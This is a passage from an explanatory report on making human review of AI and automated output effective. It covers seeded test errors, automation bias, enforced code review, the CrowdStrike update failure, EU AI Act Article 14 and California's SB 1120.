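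*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets, such as forcing people to respond more slowly or having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether a screening programme could drop the second reader and spend the time saved on seeds. Their volunteers searched noisy images for shapes standing in for tumours. Seeds raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In one of the two experiments, people using seeds took 22.8 seconds to clear an image, compared with 13.5 under double reading. The seeded method produced more hits but also more false alarms than double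 reading, with no convincing improvement in telling targets from background. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. One reader with seeds did about as well as two without, but the seeds used up the labour saved by dropping the second reader.

### Can reviewers spot the tests?

A common objection to seeding is that reviewers learn to recognise the tests, score well on them and still miss real faults. Some airport officers report noticing fakes because they look artificial. To measure how much this matters, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 officers search images from a real TIP system (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025).

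In about one image in six, the fake lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which raised the detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Fakes that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, were no easier to find. Without the misaligned fakes, the airport's overall miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Officers who relied only on odd angles would have found about a sixth of the fakes, but the airport's officers found 88%.

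The software also often put fakes in trays of loose items or uncluttered bags, where they are easy to see. Leaving out the simplest images lowered the detection rate by about ten points, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. TIP scores therefore overstate how well officers would detect real threats, more because the tests are easy than because the images look fake. Using cluttered bags more often would help with both problems, since only 6% of images of at least medium complexity had visible flaws, compared with 24% of all images.

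Familiarity with the fake threats is harder to rule out. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had two libraries of about 250 threat items each, shown from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The average officer saw about 1,650 fakes over the study, so must have seen many items more than once.

Other organisations could avoid some of this by reusing real faults. In the mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists did not notice 100 old cases mixed into their normal work over nine months. A programmer might be quicker to notice an invented bug that no colleague would plausibly write.

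### How many seeds a programme needs

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 items a day, one in 1,000 items has a real fault, and the reviewer catches about 70% of faults. To estimate that catch rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a manager needs

seeds = 1.96² × 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81.

(The 1.96 is used because 95% of chance variation falls within 1.96 standard errors of an estimate.) At two seeds a day, 81 seeds take 41 working days, or about eight weeks. Real faults turn up once every five working days, so waiting for 81 would take 405 working days, and someone would also have to learn about every fault the reviewer missed.

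More demanding questions take much longer.

| What the manager wants to know | Seeds | Working days at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| The catch rate, to within 10 points | 81 | 41 |
| The catch rate, to within 5 points | 323 | 162 |
| Whether it has fallen from 70% to 60% (with an 80% chance of detecting the fall) | about 356 before and 356 after | 178 for each period |

With two seeds a day, it would take most of a year to detect such a fall. Pooling the reviewers' results helps if the manager only wants the team's average. Ten reviewers with two seeds each per day would produce 81 results within five days, but these would not show which reviewer was struggling.

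Ranking individuals fairly is another matter, and airports have data on it. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory training. More seeds raise reliability according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

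*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁),

where *r*₁ is the present reliability and *r*₂ is the reliability with *k* times as many seeds. Officers needed an average of 125 fakes for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. At two seeds a day, even 214 would take 107 working days. The numbers also grew as scores rose, because a test that nearly everyone passes hardly separates good officers from better ones. Buser and colleagues therefore advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

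Two seeds a day would raise the share of faulty items from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so faults would still be rare. Six a day would match the airport's rate of fakes and cut the 41 days to 14, but someone would have to write three times as many seeds.

Seeding has other drawbacks outside airports. Missing a fake bomb harms nobody because it exists only on the screen, but a seeded bug or false benefit claim could take effect if the reviewer missed it, so the organisation needs a dependable way to remove it afterwards. The organisation should also seed items known to be sound, so that it can measure false alarms. An officer who flagged every bag would score 100% on TIP, and Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the system's counts mixed them with bags stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

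### Feedback and accountability

Seeds also let managers give reviewers feedback on their checking. In Cymek's control-room experiments, the prospect of individual feedback stopped partners from loafing. Le and Kunz found that people who were accountable for monitoring an AI's output were less complacent. Both results come from experiments, and a workplace would have to sustain the effect for years, among people who may come to see the scores as a way to punish them.

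Feedback can also backfire. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searches for rare and common targets. Rarity increased people's tendency to answer "nothing there" more when they learned after every item whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. A likely reason is that when targets are rare, nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. The analysis compared different studies, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

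Feedback on seeds avoids this problem because each message concerns a fault the reviewer was shown. Becker and colleagues found that seeds helped even without feedback, but they still recommend feedback because people otherwise never learn which seeds they missed. Periodic summaries are another option. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that summaries after a block of items increased the bias, but all the evidence came from one publication.

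Officers who only ever see fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once they see TIP's message that it contains no fake. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep sending real items through security even where TIP works well.

Watching reviewers more closely does not necessarily help them find rare faults. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce how much worse they did when targets were rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes attempts to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. This seemed to help in one experiment, but not in the three that followed.

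### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Romeo and Conti concluded from their review that getting people to engage with the evidence is a more promising remedy for automation bias than explanations alone. One way to do this is to withhold the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to interrupt the habit of simply accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants had to change a meal's ingredients to reduce its carbohydrates. Some gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while others had to wait for the AI's answer or click to request it. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the answer and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an employer who lets staff choose their own settings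 would probably lose much of the benefit. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A later test with professionals showed another drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Surprisingly, the extra step did not lengthen the task.

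Deciding before seeing the AI's answer therefore seems to make people rely on it less, without making them better at judging when to trust it. That helps when the AI is often wrong, but not when it is very accurate. Some people still defer to the AI, and radiologists in Pesapane's mammography experiment abandoned a correct first answer about a third of the time. The Swedish screening trial had a similar rule for the AI's marks, so the method is at least workable in a clinic.

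### Training with failures

Seeing a system fail is more vivid than being warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some people saw the software give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. The researchers then counted how many of the relevant readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

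People who had experienced failures checked more, but the researchers concluded that such training might not be enough to prevent people from following wrong advice. The study had so few participants that the researchers could easily have missed a modest reduction in errors.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the extra alertness after a visible failure seemed to disappear after one correct task. If that pattern is typical, a yearly training day will do little. Planting errors in everyday work would repeat the lesson, but someone would have to keep preparing new ones.

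### Rotation and time limits

European rules limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers rotated among four checkpoint positions. The rule fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited, but it complicates staffing. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reported interest in longer sessions and studied 60-minute ones.

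*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month field test at an international airport, which also appears in the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. In the test, 22 officers screened bags for up to 60 minutes per session, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. Detection stayed steady when the workload was low or average. When it was high, officers sped up and caught a smaller share of threats as the session went on. The researchers suggested considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. For code reviewers, this would imply that limiting the number of changes per hour may matter more than limiting hours, though nobody has shown that the result applies to code review.

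Another kind of rotation is to have people regularly do the work without the machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, gave people back the gauge-watching task for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and those people later caught more of the automation's failures. Like the 1993 experiment, this was a laboratory simulation. People work without the machine's help during those ten minutes, which may be acceptable for reading scans but not for flying in bad weather.

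### Sending only doubtful cases to people

The remaining remedy is to change what the reviewer sees. An AI that can estimate its own uncertainty could display it, or could settle the clear cases and send people the rest. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that displaying confidence helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not by itself make their joint decisions more accurate. For that, people also need knowledge that the AI lacks.

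Routing only doubtful items to reviewers makes better use of their time and raises the share of faulty items in what they see. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faults when reading everything, and 85% when reading only doubtful items with more time for each. Routing then catches more faults overall only if the AI sends on more than 0.70 ÷ 0.85 = 82% of them. Below that, the reviewer's improvement doesn't make up for the faults that the AI confidently passes.

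Breast screening may meet that condition, since the software used in the Swedish trial had given its highest risk score to more than 82% of the cancers found at screening. But the Swedish and Spanish trials routed scans by risk rather than by uncertainty, so people also reviewed the scans with the clearest cancers.

Simpson, a training director at the airport scanner maker Smiths Detection, describes the same shift at airports in *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*. Simpson writes that AI now makes most routine decisions in many places, while officers increasingly handle the uncertain cases. This is a vendor's description, and it includes no figure for how many threats the AI misses. Seeds shown only to officers would not measure that, because they never pass through the AI. An airport would have to test the AI separately and have people examine a random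 sample of the bags it clears.

### What banks said in 2026

Banks have begun to worry about these problems, but there is little sign that they use the remedies. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US bank professionals to name the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%) and a skills gap (21%). Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank, said of AI's improving output, "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should."

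The article's proposals come from a consultant, Leigh Coney, who suggests planting errors in AI output and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. No bank in the article describes planting errors. Coney also suggests having reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking, rotating reviews among teams, and assigning one person each week to act as the "AI skeptic".

Some of this fits poorly with the experiments. Anonymous results may be kinder, but they lose the benefit of individual feedback. Private scores for each reviewer would keep that benefit without embarrassing anyone in front of colleagues. A designated sceptic might find more errors, but might also lead everyone else to check less carefully. Confidence ratings take little effort to collect, and the bank could use them to identify a reviewer who is often sure and wrong, provided that it has seeds or audits to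 compare them with.

Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, doubts that companies will want to pay people to check AI's work. In his example, an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes, and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank could easily advertise the three minutes without mentioning the verification time. Hall expects constant commercial pressure to remove the reviewer, because agents and people together cost more than agents alone.

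## Making review compulsory and covering for absent reviewers

Hall expects constant pressure to remove the reviewer. Enforced review makes this harder through a rule or technical block that stops work from taking effect until someone records a required check. It guarantees that a check is recorded, but not that the reviewer looked carefully. It also forces an organisation to decide what happens to the work when the reviewer is away.

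### How enforced review works

Software teams have had versions of compulsory review for fifty years. Kamalı and colleagues recount that the formal inspections Fagan introduced in 1976 required someone to verify every correction against a checklist before a program could proceed. Open-source projects later relied on a trusted maintainer to judge when a change was ready. In 2006 Google introduced a tool for reviewing changes before they joined its shared code, and GitHub spread the practice after 2008. One study that Kamalı and colleagues cite found that 75% of GitHub projects required peer review of every contribution.

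GitHub can enforce such a requirement by protecting a branch, which is a separately developed version of the program. Suppose the company with the odd-looking February 29 rule protects the main branch of its billing program and names the engineer who remembers the rule as the owner of the billing files. The company still has to settle five questions, and each answer leaves a gap.

| Question | Rule for the billing program | Possible gap |
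|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | Any pull request that changes a billing file | A change to a file elsewhere alters the bills |
| Who may approve? | The owner, unless she is the author | She tells a coding agent to write the change, then approves it |
| What does the block stop? | Merging into the main branch | Someone edits the settings of the live program directly |
| What does the record show? | Who approved which version, and when | The author adds code after the approval |
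| Who may override? | Two named managers, who must give a reason | Administrators can bypass the rule without giving one |

A company can close some of these gaps with settings. GitHub, for example, can cancel an approval when the author adds new code, and can apply the rule to administrators too. But no setting can show whether the owner read the change before approving it.

### Two weeks without the owner

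If the owner goes on holiday, the block stays in place and 50 changes pile up. The company could stop all work on billing, name a deputy, let an AI reviewer approve changes, or use a staged release. In a staged release, a change goes to a small group of users first and reaches everyone else only if nothing goes wrong.

In the earlier example, two of the 50 changes contain a serious fault, the owner catches 80% of such faults, and a substitute catches 50%. Suppose also that an AI reviewer catches 60%, and that half of all serious faults become obvious within a day of use.

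| Choice | Serious faults that reach every customer | Serious faults that reach only 1% of customers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop work until she returns | 0.4 | 0 | Weeks |
| A deputy approves | 1 | 0 | Little |
| An AI reviewer approves | 0.8 | 0 | Almost none |
| Nobody reviews, and 1% of customers get each change a day early | 1 | 1 | A day |
| A deputy approves, then 1% of customers get each change a day early | 0.5 | 0.5 | About a day |

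On these figures, using a deputy and a staged release together is almost as safe as waiting for the owner. This assumes the deputy catches silent faults as often as obvious ones, but people in the coding-agent experiment did not. If only silent faults get past the deputy, the small group of customers who get the release first won't notice them either, and the staged release adds no protection.

Removing the February 29 rule would cause a fault of this kind. If someone removes it in December 2026, every customer's bills will look right until the next leap day, in 2028. Only someone who knew the reason for the rule, or read it in a note beside the code, would stop the change.

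An AI reviewer would need that note as well. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, objects more generally that an AI checker can be wrong, so somebody has to check it. A person who approves work because an unverified AI passed it is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. The objection is weaker if the company has measured what its AI reviewer catches. A cautious company could also let the AI reviewer block changes but not approve them, so that it adds a check without replacing the deputy.

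Stopping all work is right for a few changes, such as one to the code that charges customers' cards. Doing this for every change would leave the owner with a long backlog and give her colleagues a strong reason to use the override.

### Failing closed and failing open

A system fails closed if work stops when the check is missing, and fails open if work goes ahead anyway. A bank vault should stay locked in a power cut, while a fire exit should unlock. For a single piece of work, holding it is worthwhile if

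chance of a serious fault × chance that the reviewer would catch it × harm if it gets through > cost of the delay.

In the billing example, 4% of changes have a serious fault and the owner catches 80% of those faults. If a serious fault costs $50,000, waiting for her review saves an average of 0.04 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $1,600 per change. If delaying a new feature costs $200, the company should wait for her review. Delaying a fix for a security hole that criminals are already using might cost $20,000, so the company should release it and have the owner review it afterwards.

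Failing closed therefore suits work that can wait and where a mistake would do harm that is large or hard to undo, while failing open suits work where delay is the main danger and a mistake is easy to reverse. Many organisations can do better than either by falling back on a slower check. For example, when the software in the Swedish screening trial produced no score, the women got ordinary double reading.

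Some systems fail open without anyone choosing this. The take-off warning on the Northwest jet at Detroit gave no alarm when it was out of action, and the crew took off. An enforced check avoids this if it requires an explicit "pass" rather than treating the absence of a warning as one. Michigan's fraud program also had a dangerous default, since a finding took effect unless the claimant responded in time. The missing review harmed the claimant at no loss to the agency.

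### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that had passed an automated check but crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where it can block attacks but a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company tested new versions of the program automatically and manually, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out small data files that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. An automated "Content Validator" checked these files, but the company didn't release them in stages.

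CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how the fault got through:

1. In February 2024 the company added a way to detect a new kind of attack. The definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. Every test file accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases.
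3. Four files that used the feature went out in March and April and worked, for the same reason.
4. On July 19 a new file required a particular value for the 21st input. The validator also expected 21 inputs, so it passed the file. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

The validator and the definition it worked from contained the same error, so comparing them could not reveal it. Comparing the *Royal Majesty*'s paper plot with its electronic map had the same weakness. A human reviewer reading the file would probably have approved it too, unless they knew that the program supplied only 20 inputs. Loading the file on a test computer would have been a better check than another reviewer's approval.

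CrowdStrike did not do that for each new file. According to its preliminary review, it relied on the tests from March, on the earlier files having worked, and on "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The first four files had not tested the part that failed, so their success was weak evidence for the fifth.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix computers that had already crashed. About 99% of the affected program's installations were back online by July 29. If the file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, and the company could have stopped the release at that point.

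CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages, first to a small test group and then to wider groups. It waits at each stage to collect data and can withdraw a file if problems appear. It also tests each new file, lets customers decide when and where to receive updates, and has changed the program so that a missing input no longer causes a crash. This is the company's own account, though the company openly admits several failures and hired two outside firms to review the code.

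The company treated the files differently to deliver them faster, because customers are exposed to new attacks while they wait for a file. But a faulty file could do the same harm whether the company classed it as code or as data. A rule that requires review only for "code" has the gap shown in the first row of the billing table.

Staged release works well for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed machines almost at once. It works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects a share *q* of machines, the chance that a first group of *n* machines reveals it is

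1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once is 63% in a group of 1,000 machines and 95% in a group of 3,000. Somebody still has to notice the failure and connect it with the update.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Governments have begun to require human review of AI by law. The EU's AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of" automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly.

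The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. "Separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, which affected how hard people checked in the Berlin experiments. National or EU law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could do great harm.

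None of this applies yet, because a 2026 amending law published on EUR-Lex postponed the high-risk rules, which were due that August. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

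The duty about automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that to prove a decision was biased, a court would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, which is often impossible. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead of requiring awareness of it. The crew experiment described earlier supports their doubt, since training reduced only one kind of error. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

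*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show whether oversight is effective. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than to confirm that the operator would press it in time.

### Insurance denials in California

California's Senate Bill 1120 took effect in January 2025, after a year in which insurers denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in the state, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Under the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI system or other software tool may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make that decision, after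 considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances.

The law lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve a request but allows only a clinician to refuse one, because a wrongful refusal usually harms a patient more than a wrongful approval. A software company would do the opposite and require a person for approvals, because a faulty release usually does more damage than a wrongly blocked change.

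The law also covers cases where a reviewer is unavailable. An insurer normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, or 72 hours in urgent cases. If it can't decide in time because it has to consult an expert, it must tell the patient and the provider in writing which expert it needs and when to expect a decision. The care isn't automatically approved when a refusal is blocked, so a patient whose insurer is short of reviewers still has to wait.

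PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that other states are also moving from general AI rules to rules about insurance decisions. A further California law extends the principle to treatment from January 1, 2027. It requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when AI informs care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

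### When the signature is a formality

Requiring a reviewer's signature does not ensure that a review takes place. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, and some sued the company in 2023.

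At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. If an insurer has to obtain a doctor's signature but does not have to show that the doctor read anything, it can save a lot of money by treating the signature as a formality.

The signature can also shift blame from the company to the signer. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system without having real control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. A doctor or engineer who signs hundreds of decisions a day may protect the company in the same way, by bearing responsibility for decisions made under a workload the company chose.

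This is a strong objection to a bare signature, but it doesn't show that enforced review is useless. SB 1120 partly addresses it by requiring a denial letter to a doctor to give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the signer may have to explain the decision to a colleague. The state penalizes the insurer, not the individual who signed. A clinician who signs without considering the patient's history also breaks the law, even though a human made the decision. This is hard to prove because the record looks the same whether or not the clinician considered the history.

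### Rules about the quality of review

A rule could instead require the conditions that make review effective, and ask for evidence of each.

| Condition | EU Article 14 | California SB 1120 | Evidence an inspector could request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | Deadlines, but no minimum | Decisions per reviewer per hour |
| Competence | Ability to understand the system's limits | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | Qualifications, and results on test cases |
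| Authority | Power to override or stop the system | Only a clinician may refuse care | How often reviewers disagree, and what happens when they do |
| Measured catch rate | No requirement | Periodic review of the software's performance, not the clinician's | Share of seeded errors caught |

A minimum review time would rule out decisions that take 1.2 seconds, but reviewers could leave a file open while they did something else, and the circuit-board experiment suggests that even time spent looking doesn't guarantee attention. The catch rate for planted errors is harder to fake because it measures the result. It also avoids part of the problem Laux and Ruschemeier raise, because the person who plants an error knows the right answer, which may be unknown in a real case. Planted errors can show that a reviewer or a department often accepts wrong advice, but not that bias affected a particular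 patient's claim.

A manager who counts only the errors that reviewers find may not notice when they start missing more. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 items, 2% of which contain an error, and catch 70% of the errors. They find 14 and miss 6. If the volume then doubles and the rush halves their catch rate to 35%, they still find 14 but miss 26.

Naito therefore argues that an institution has to keep the work within its reviewers' capacity:

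number of items × reviewer time needed per item ≤ reviewer time available.

Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. If it grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers doubles, the workload per reviewer returns to its original level after ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

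Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review, using features that a clerk or a program can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application. Work above the limit would have to wait. This could be unfair to someone with a long but deserving application, and Naito acknowledges that the model rests on assumed figures. The proposal is meant for institutions that must accept submissions from anyone. A software company can stay within its review capacity more easily because it controls how many coding agents it runs.

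### Planning for absence

A deputy is useful only if they can do the job before the owner leaves. In cross-training, the billing engineer's deputy might review one change in five, record a verdict and then compare it with hers. At five changes a day, this adds one review a day, or about 250 a year. When the two disagreed, the deputy would see what to learn, and the engineer would see which of her reasons she has never written down. The deputy also needs the engineer's authority, because if a sales manager can overrule the deputy while the engineer is away, nobody is covering that part of her job.

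The handover has to be explicit too. Before the copilot left, the captain of the Boeing in the Überlingen collision confirmed aloud that he had taken control. A software team could change the named owner in the system before the reviewer's holiday starts, so that requests go to the deputy automatically.

Some emergencies will need an exception, and writing the rules in advance is safer than arguing about them during an outage. Useful rules state which kinds of work qualify, who may approve the exception, how long it lasts and who reviews the work afterwards. For the billing program, two managers might release an urgent repair to 1% of customers, provided the owner reads it on her first day back. If she hasn't approved it within a week of her return, the system could bar further changes to that file until she does. Counting the exceptions is also worthwhile, because a team that uses its emergency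 route every week has effectively stopped requiring review.

People can cover for an unavailable machine only if they can still work without it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. It issued further advice on this in 2017. The advice isn't binding and concerns flying skills, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how often a reviewer should practise.

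Reviewers can practise working unaided at less risk than pilots can. A radiologist or programmer can review some items alone and then run the AI, which may still catch what the person missed. Comparing the two sets of results also gives the organisation a record of how well its people do alone, which the accounting firm lacked when it withdrew its depreciation software.

An organisation can test all these arrangements by scheduling an absence. US banking regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties each year. The purpose is to expose fraud that needs the perpetrator's constant attention, but the absence would also show whether a deputy can do the work. If the billing engineer's colleagues call her on the third day, the company learns what its cover arrangements lack while she is still available to help.
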